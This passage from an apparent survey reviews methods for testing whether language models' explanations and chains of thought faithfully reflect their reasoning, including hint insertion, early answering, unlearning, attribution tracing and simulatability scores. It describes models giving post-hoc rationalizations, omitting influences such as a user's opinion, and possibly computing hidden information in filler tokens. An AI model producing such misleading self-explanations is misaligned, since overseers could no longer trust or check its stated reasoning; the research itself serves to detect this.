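Suppose *p* is 0.10 for the original question and chain, 0.40 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.45 when only the chain was written with the hint present. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.35. In the main experiments with the professor's opinion, every indirect effect was clearly above zero, even though the chains did not mention the professor. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the chains were not purely post-hoc rationalizations.

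It does show that the text of the chains could affect the answer. But a rationalization could pass the same test. If the hint had already determined the model's answer and the model then wrote a persuasive argument for it, pasting that argument under the original question would probably also make that answer more likely.

Zaman and Srivastava are still right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of an explanation false, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. To find a false statement, a tester has to examine what the explanation does contain, as a second test by Atanasova and colleagues attempts to do. One model had explained a "neutral" answer by writing that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered that the first implies the second. The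 model therefore did not apply its stated reason when tested on it separately. Between 8% and 10% of e-SNLI explanations failed this test, but the researchers could build a new pair for fewer than half of the questions.

Some omissions also come close to misstatement. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% and explained that he might be sweeping inside. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the probability rose to 93.8%. The new explanation left out the added word and said that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The sweeping may have contributed to the answer, but it was in both versions of the text, so it cannot explain why the answer changed, and a reader who took it as the deciding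 reason would be wrong.

How much an omission matters therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. If they are checking whether a user's opinion can sway the model, the explanation needs to mention that opinion, and calling an explanation that doesn't "incomplete" makes the failure no less serious. If they want to know whether the stated reasons affected the answer, they can't tell from the omission.

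### Training models to mention what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the correlational test into a training reward. In their example, a question asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation receives a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If the answer stays the same, the rewards are reversed. The researchers used equal numbers of insertions that changed the answer and insertions that didn't, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would average only 0.5.

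They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on sentence pairs and questions about social situations. Phi started near zero. After reinforcement learning with random inserted words, it reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With suggested answers, such as a teacher's opinion, the reported scores were 0.664 and 0.607. If errors were equally common in both directions, a phi of 0.664 would mean that mention and influence agreed in 83% of cases.

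The improvement carried over to new collections of questions, where phi reached 0.691, but it carried over poorly to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, reached a phi of 0.178 on suggested answers, or about 59% agreement when guessing would give 50%. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model improved on random words after training on suggested answers. Developers can't yet count on this kind of training to make explanations disclose unforeseen influences.

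Cheah and colleagues also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this fairly well on familiar kinds of questions, but their written explanations still didn't mention the influence. The comparison is harder to assess for suggested answers because the paper prints identical scores for this training and for reinforcement learning, which may be a copying error.

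Training on explanations may work better than training on yes-or-no answers. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) identified the input word whose removal most reduced the probability of a model's answer, then trained the model to name that word as its explanation. When a 13-billion-parameter model classified short messages by sentiment, removing the word it named changed its answer in 25.5% of cases after training, up from 14.0% before. Models trained this way also became better at rewriting a sentence to reverse their answer, though some other combinations of task and explanation type showed no gain.

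The reinforcement-learning scores are also uncertain because Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training, and training may have changed the models' decisions as well as their explanations. They did not measure how far the decisions shifted, so they cannot say how much of the rise in phi came from better disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something harmless, but they give readers less of the surrounding reasoning to check.

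## Testing reasoning by altering the steps or the model

Adding a hint to a question can show that an explanation leaves something out, but not whether the answer depended on the stated reasons. Chains of thought allow a more direct test because the model writes its reasoning before its answer. A researcher can alter the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same regardless of the alterations, the reasoning looks like a post-hoc rationalization.

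### Four alterations

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight collections of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and correctly answered that 7.2% of Huhulians own at least four.

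For early answering, the researchers cut the chain off after each sentence in turn and ask the model to answer without further reasoning. If the model already chooses (D) before it has written the multiplication, the later sentences probably did not influence its choice.

To add a mistake, a second model rewrites one sentence to make it wrong, and the tested model writes the rest of the chain from there. In the Huhulian example, the 24% became 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose (C), 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues note that the model often picks the option nearest to its result. The nearest option here was (D), 7.2%, which was its original answer. If it had chosen (D) again, the test would have shown no effect, even though the model had used the mistake in its calculation.

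Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information. A model could in principle encode useful information in its choice of words or punctuation, and rewording would probably destroy it. A second model rewords the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the tested model finishes it.

Replacing the reasoning chain with filler, in this case a row of dots, tests whether length alone helps. A model performs computation for each piece of text it processes, so a longer chain allows more computation before the answer, whatever the chain contains.

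### The early-answer curve

Lanham and colleagues summarize early answering by plotting how often the shortened chain leads to the same answer as the full one. Suppose that a set of four-sentence chains gives these invented results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full chain | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

If straight lines join the points and the whole chain has length 1, each sentence covers a width of 0.25. The area under the curve is the width times the average height of each piece:

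area under = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70

area over = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

If the reasoning never affected the answer, the curve would be flat at 100% and the area over it would be 0. A larger area means the answer depended on more of the text. Chains differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues calculate the area for each length and weight it by the share of chains with that length. If 60% of the chains had four sentences and an area of 0.30, and 40% had five sentences and an area of 0.20, the overall figure would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.26. They calculate a similar area for added mistakes, based on where in the chain the mistake occurs.

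### The findings of 2023

The results varied greatly between tasks, as five of the eight show:

| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
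| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three collections of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other task except algebra. The reasoning must have changed many LogiQA answers, about as many from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

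Some of these areas could not have been very large. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, the two answers can differ in at most 8% of cases, because they are identical whenever both are right. A small area on easy questions may therefore show only that the model did not need written reasoning to answer them.

The same explanation probably accounts for the study's best-known result, that larger models seemed less faithful. For this comparison, Lanham and colleagues counted how often the answer changed when the model reasoned first. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. (Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from reasoning.) Similarly, when the models added two to sixteen numbers, reasoning changed fewer answers as the models got larger or the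 sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model may be able to reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, and so depend less on the text. That would make the text less informative about the answer, but it doesn't mean that larger models misdescribe their reasoning more often.

Paraphrasing hardly changed accuracy, which is evidence against the wording containing a code that contributed much to the model's performance. Dots did not improve accuracy, and slightly lowered it on two tasks. The result for dots no longer holds for every model. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, while *Think Fast* (2026) reports no overall effect across a range of benchmarks.

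The three-dot test that Zaman and Srivastava used serves a different purpose from the original filler test, which measured whether average accuracy improved. The three-dot test scores each chain separately and is almost the same as early answering with no sentences kept.

### Two routes to one answer

An unchanged answer does not prove that the model didn't use its written reasoning. When researchers cut off the Huhulian chain before the multiplication, the model still has the question and may multiply the two percentages internally. It may get 7.2% this way even if it would have taken the figure from the text when given the full chain. Highlights have the same problem, as in the example of the review that called a film "boring and dull".

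Suppose a model relies on its written reasoning in 60 of 100 cases, but would have reached the same answer without it in 45 of those 60. Removing the reasoning would change the answer in only 15 cases. A tester who read the other 85 as rationalizations would be wrong about 45 of them.

Tutek and colleagues' main objection to altering the text is that deleting a fact from the reasoning doesn't delete it from the weights, so the model may supply it again. They argue that such tests are valid only if the question affects the answer solely through the reasoning. A designer can ensure this by having a program compute the answer from the written steps, as some systems for step-by-step proofs do, but an ordinary language model always has access to the question when it answers.

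Models also have alternative internal routes to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" using both a two-step route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut that does not pass through Texas. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) similarly distinguishes primary from alternative paths for recalling a single fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

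### Dependence on something other than the meaning

A changed answer is also ambiguous. A model that follows an inserted mistake has clearly used the altered text, but it may have reached its original answer another way. Tutek and colleagues point out that a mistake can draw the model away from the reasoning it would otherwise have used. In that case, the test shows that the text can influence the answer, but not that the original text did.

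The last sentences of a chain cause a further problem because they almost always state the answer. Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole chains because the model could then have simply copied the stated answer. Early answering has a related weakness. If a model gives two options similar probabilities and its chain ends with "the correct answer is choice (D)", cutting off that sentence may change the answer even if the argument before it contributed nothing.

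The experiments with filler are an extreme case because the dots have no relevant meaning. Brauer and colleagues used questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They paired questions that added the same number to different facts and put 100 dots after each. They then copied the internal states the model had stored at the dots from one run into the other. In 13% of cases, the model gave the answer to the question the states came from. Even when that answer did not come first, it typically rose from 96th to 11th place among all possible continuations.

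The text was the same before and after the copying, so readers could not have seen why the answer changed. The answer depended on what the model had computed at the dots, and the dots did not describe that computation. A model could also compute something while processing ordinary sentences that don't mention it. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, and say they cannot confirm that any chain is faithful without independent knowledge of the model's internal process.

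### Removing a step from the model

Tutek and colleagues change the model rather than the text. They divide a chain of thought into sentences and train the model to be less likely to write one of them, such as a statement that light can travel through a vacuum, at the same point in its reasoning. They then ask the original question again and have the model answer without writing out any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model had been using the information in that sentence.

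This training can easily damage other abilities, and in early attempts the models often lost the ability to write reasoning. Tutek and colleagues therefore train only on content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, and update only one part of each layer, where earlier research had located stored facts. They also penalize changes to the model's predictions on four reasoning steps from other questions.

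They check the result in three ways. Efficacy measures how much less probable the step has become:

efficacy = (probability before − probability after) / probability before

Across four models and four sets of questions, average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72%. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for 100%, because a model that could no longer produce the sentence would probably have lost some fluency too. Specificity, the share of answers to 20 other questions from the same set that stayed the same, averaged between 94.8% and 99.5%. Accuracy on the broad exam collection MMLU fell by no more than 0.3 points.

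A chain counts as faithful if unlearning any one of its steps changes the model's preferred answer. Between 22% and 71% of chains passed, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake did. The difference was large for Llama 3 8B on elementary science questions, where unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 18%. Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests which alter the text may underestimate faithfulness.

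They describe their percentages as a lower bound, because the training may have failed to remove the relevant knowledge, or the model may have another way to reach the answer that does not depend on the unlearned step.

The percentages may also be too high, because a chain passes if any one of its steps does, and each step adds another chance of accidental damage. If each round of unlearning changes 3% of unrelated answers, as a specificity of 97% implies, then five separate rounds would change an unrelated answer at least once in about 1 − 0.97⁵ = 14% of cases. This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the accidental changes are independent and because some of the "unrelated" questions actually needed the unlearned fact. But it suggests that a pass rate of 22% is much weaker evidence than one of 71%.

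Tutek and colleagues also found that pass rates rose with efficacy, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful, since removing more of a step changes more answers. But more forceful training also does more damage, as they acknowledge, and that damage could partly explain the correlation.

After unlearning, the models often wrote different reasoning as well. A language model that compared the old and new chains judged that they supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases. However, the researchers had selected cases where the model's answer had changed both with and without written reasoning, so it is unsurprising that most of the new chains no longer supported the old answer.

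A more basic limit is that Tutek and colleagues test the answer the model gives without reasoning, and only on questions where it matches the answer given after reasoning. A pass therefore shows that the model's direct answer relies on knowledge that the chain also states, but not that writing the chain had any effect. The matching requirement also excludes cases in which reasoning changed the model's answer, which Lanham and colleagues count as the clearest sign of dependence on the text.

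### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also try to identify the process that produced an output and compare it with the model's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as "Texas" or "a number ending in 6". They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an output.

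For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other deals only with the last digit. It works like a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths produce 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it is correct and plausible, but it only partly matches the traced computation. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit, but the trace contains no carrying or separate addition of the tens.

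Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training shaped whatever internal process gave the right sums, but that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data. If so, mismatches between its explanations and that process would be unsurprising even if the model had no tendency to deceive.

A trace of the substitute model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers also intervened in the real one. They used a passage that cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where a volume's publication year is 1959 plus its number. Replacing the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" features with "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This confirms that the table-like features affect the last digit, even when the text contains no explicit sum.

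Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes reveal a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and researchers can't interpret the differences. A trace without carrying is therefore good evidence about the main paths, but the model could still be carrying elsewhere.

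The result also depends on people choosing which features to group and what to call them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to automate that work on about 200 addition problems. The automatic labels were either too narrow, such as individual digits, or too vague, such as "numeric context", and they did not reveal the two paths. For now, people can use this kind of tracing to show that a particular explanation misdescribes a computation, but it is far from ready for routine use in checking explanations.

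### Deleting the concepts that two runs share

A test from September 2026 examines internal features on a larger scale. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang and colleagues run a model twice on each question, once to answer directly and once to answer after a chain of thought. At the point where the model is about to answer, a tool called a sparse autoencoder translates its internal state into a long list of features, most of them inactive. The researchers identify the features that are active in both runs, delete them from the direct run and measure the effect on the answer:

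Δp = p(answer) − p(answer without the shared features)

A large Δp means the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the reasoning. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of faithfulness, and a Δp near zero as a possible sign of rationalization.

They tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about mathematics, logic and science. As a control, they deleted the same number of random unshared features, which had almost no effect. Deleting the same number of the most strongly active features had only slightly more effect than deleting the shared ones. The shared features therefore seem to matter for the answer.

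Overlap between the two runs did not predict Δp well. When overlap was above the median, Δp was above its own median in 54% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Δp also depends on which layer is examined. For most of the models, it was highest in the middle-to-late layers, and for Llama 3.1 8B it could differ by 0.3 between adjacent layers. A single figure for a model could hide these differences, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average over layers.

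Larger models scored somewhat higher than smaller ones from the same family. In Qwen3 8B, deleting the shared features had 96% of the effect of deleting all the active features on the logic questions, compared with 90% in Qwen3 1.7B. This seems to contradict the 2023 finding about size, but the measures are very different. Lanham and colleagues counted the cases where reasoning changed the answer, while Wang and colleagues and Tutek and colleagues excluded them.

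The main difficulty is that a rationalization could also produce a high Δp. If a model's answer is already fixed before it writes an argument for it, the argument will probably involve many of the concepts behind the answer. The question is also present in both runs, so some shared features may come from the question rather than the reasoning. Wang and colleagues checked that the shared features were not just markers of the chosen option or features that are active everywhere. They acknowledge that their measure detects the reuse of features and does not establish whether a chain is faithful.

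### Putting internal states into words

In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues proposed VERITAS in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. The method uses the Jacobian lens, a mathematical tool that estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. This lets the researchers describe states from different layers in the same vocabulary.

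The method starts with pairs of reasoning chains for the same question, one labeled "faithful" and the other "unfaithful". It divides each chain into five phases and, for every layer and phase, finds the five words most closely associated with the faithful side. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the model's internal states match these words, where the matches occur, and how they change from one layer or phase to the next. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to predict the label.

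In one set of chains, those labelled faithful matched words such as "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess" more strongly than those labelled unfaithful. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that faithful reasoning stays closer to the information in the question, while unfaithful reasoning moves early to explaining and reporting.

They compared VERITAS with other methods on five datasets. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful chains and the share of unfaithful chains that a method classifies correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5.

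| Method | Using Qwen3 4B | Using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Classifier on the internal state at the last word | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| Early answering | 0.607 | 0.564 |
| Language model as judge | 0.575 | 0.502 |

VERITAS did best on chains that had followed a misleading hint, where the label depends on whether the chain states that the hint was used (0.852 and 0.884). It did much worse on biomedical questions (0.641 and 0.621). The judges had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their low scores are weak evidence of how a stronger judge would perform. A classifier trained on one set of questions kept 88% to 90% of its performance on another, which suggests that it had learned more than patterns specific to the first set.

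Four of the five datasets come from FaithCoT-Bench, so the doubts about whether its expert labels describe the model's process apply to VERITAS too.

The internal states raise a bigger problem, because they usually don't come from the model that wrote the chain. Wang, He and colleagues feed each finished chain into Qwen3 or Llama and record that model's internal states, but many of the chains came from other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If two models produced the same chain for the same question by different processes, VERITAS would give both the same score, as would a human rater. Llama's own chains may be an exception when Llama also processes them. For the rest, the method describes how one model processes another model's chain, so its accuracy must come from clues in the text.

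## Testing whether an explanation helps predict the model

Researchers can also test an explanation by asking an observer to predict the model's outputs, once without the explanation and once with it. The observer can be a person or another model. The improvement in accuracy is a measure of simulatability, or how much the explanation helps an observer predict the model's outputs:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

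The model's behaviour can prove a reader's prediction wrong, so this test does more than collect readers' opinions. Someone who believes the sentence about debts will expect an applicant with low debts to get the loan. If model B refuses her because of her postcode, the prediction is wrong, however convincing the sentence was.

The test still doesn't measure the process directly. If most applicants from the refused postcodes have high debts and hardly anyone else does, the same observer will usually predict model B correctly. The sentence would then be useful even though it is unfaithful, like the invented heat map. A copy of the model's weights would fail the test despite being faithful, because it doesn't help an observer predict anything.

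### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer predicts the same output that the explanation is about. An explanation that ends with "so the review is negative" gives away the answer, even if its reasons are nonsense. Researchers call this leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI. They wanted to measure what the rest of the explanation contributes, though they don't regard leakage as a fault.

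Their observer is T5, a small language model that they trained to predict the outputs of the model under test. It predicts each output from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The gain for a case is 1 if adding the explanation to the question turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives equal weight to the two groups:

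LAS = ½ × (average gain when the explanation leaks + average gain when it doesn't)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer. For these, the observer is right 81 times from the question alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 0.10. For the other ten, the observer is right six times without the explanation and four times with it, a gain of −0.20. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is ½ × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.05.

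Hase and colleagues found something similar with one of the models they tested on sentence pairs. The observer predicted 93.7% of the model's answers when given its explanations, but LAS was −15.8 points because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. Human explanations of human answers had an LAS of 4.3 points on the same task and 14.7 on common-sense questions.

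Crowdworkers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Their ratings had little relation to LAS and were most closely related to leakage. On sentence pairs, explanations that gave away the answer averaged 3.21 and the others 3.02. The difference is small, but it suggests that people partly reward an explanation for pointing clearly at its conclusion.

LAS weights the groups of leaking and non-leaking explanations equally, so it is unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% leak, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. The choice of observer also matters. When three of the researchers replaced T5 as the observer for 600 cases, their case-by-case gains correlated with T5's at only 0.29.

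### Predicting answers to changed questions

Leakage is much less of a problem if the observer has to predict the model's answer to a different question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

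In their procedure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write related questions for each explanation. People then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. For instance, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, while "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. The researchers discard questions without an implied answer and put the rest to the model. Let *C* be the set of remaining questions:

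precision = number of questions in *C* where the model gives the implied answer / number of questions in *C*

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. If the average similarity among the six questions is 0.3, generality is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. The measures are separate because an explanation can apply to many different questions and still predict the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two.

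On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81% with chains of thought and 84% with explanations written after the answer. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

A coherent and factually correct explanation can still mislead readers about how a model will answer similar questions. GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. Someone who read only the original explanation would have had no reason to object to it.

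Precision and plausibility were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.012 (0.021 using ranks). Two annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the result. They also argue that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise. However, the 0.38 measures only the noise in the plausibility ratings. The precision scores must have been noisy too, because each explanation had ten related questions and implied an answer to only about six of them. The plausibility ratings also covered both factual correctness and coherence. The study found no sign that more plausible explanations are better for predicting the model, but it could have missed a modest relation.

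A failed prediction doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful either. A model that treats omnivores as able to use chopsticks, but doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, could answer "no" for pigs without being inconsistent. Precision also has no baseline. If an observer could predict 75% of the answers from general knowledge, a precision of 80% would be a small improvement.

These measures suit questions with a few fixed answers. For tasks such as summarizing, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead counts a prediction as correct if the model's text falls within the range of outputs the observer expects.

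### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) combines changed questions with a baseline. It covers 18 then-current models from five families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3). Each model answers binary questions and explains its answers. The questions come from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas involving a car.

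For six of the datasets, the researchers drew the related questions from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. This keeps the changes realistic, and the observer needs less outside knowledge than with freely written questions. The moral dilemmas have a different structure, so the researchers paired scenarios of the same type that put different people or animals at risk. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

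Five other models served as observers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the model's next answer with and without the explanation. The researchers averaged the five accuracies and divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

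For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.37% to 81.19%, so the normalized gain was 10.82/29.63 = 36.5%. A gain of 100% would mean that explanations allowed perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that they made predictions worse. All 18 models had positive gains, ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
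|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
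| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Model size had a mixed effect on the gain. The gain rose with every step up in size among the six Qwen models, but levelled off after 4 billion parameters among the Gemma models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 33.8%, did better than the larger Opus, and Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability.

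The last column gives the share of cases in which all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", and the share ranges from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models listed. That label is slightly too strong, because the definition doesn't require any observer to have been right without the explanation. The model's answers to some of the related questions may have been hard to predict anyway.

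At least one of these explanations was clearly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle can't have determined both choices.

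So a model's explanations can be informative about its behaviour even when some of them are false. Someone who reads GPT-5.2's explanations will, on average, predict it better than someone who sees only its answers, but the average doesn't show which explanations to trust. The normalized gain also differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4%).

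### Where the gain comes from

Some of the gain comes from correcting a common error. Without an explanation, the observers often predicted that a small change in the record would change the model's answer when it did not. Qwen3-32B made this error in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 20.4% with the explanation. Almost any good argument for the original answer might reduce this error, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

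The researchers tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Explained model's family | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers better than another model's explanations did. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of factors, including her low pay and junior position. When the record was changed to show longer service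 and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

But explanations borrowed from other models still provided 88% to 95% of the gain, even though those models had no access to the process they were supposedly explaining. They may have done well because different models weigh medical or financial facts in similar ways. Most of the gain therefore does not show that models can report on themselves. The remaining difference of about two to four percentage points is stronger evidence that they can.

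The gain also depends on the observer's ability. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. The study normalizes each gain by dividing it by the room for improvement, but the choice of observer still affects the result, which is 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The studies also differ on which kind of explanation predicts best. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' explanations to users predicted better than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that chains of thought predicted better than the alternatives it tested on reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-5 mini as the main judge.

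### Human observers and less orderly tasks

Explanations may help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant abandoned a correct prediction about police officers because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

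In the same study, weak model judges gained about 30 percentage points and strong ones 15. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations can help users understand a model, but explicitly do not claim that the explanations are faithful.

If prediction is a good test, it could also serve as a training reward. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded chains of thought that helped a second model, the observer, predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the change removed a planted hint, the observer's score rose by 35 points. With more varied changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least", it rose by only about 2 points. These varied questions were harder than average because the researchers had deliberately kept ones on which the observer and the model disagreed. Even so, models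 seem to learn to disclose a known kind of influence far more easily than to write reasoning that predicts their behaviour in general.

The positive result from February may also depend on its orderly questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Observers had to predict whether edits like this would change what a model did.

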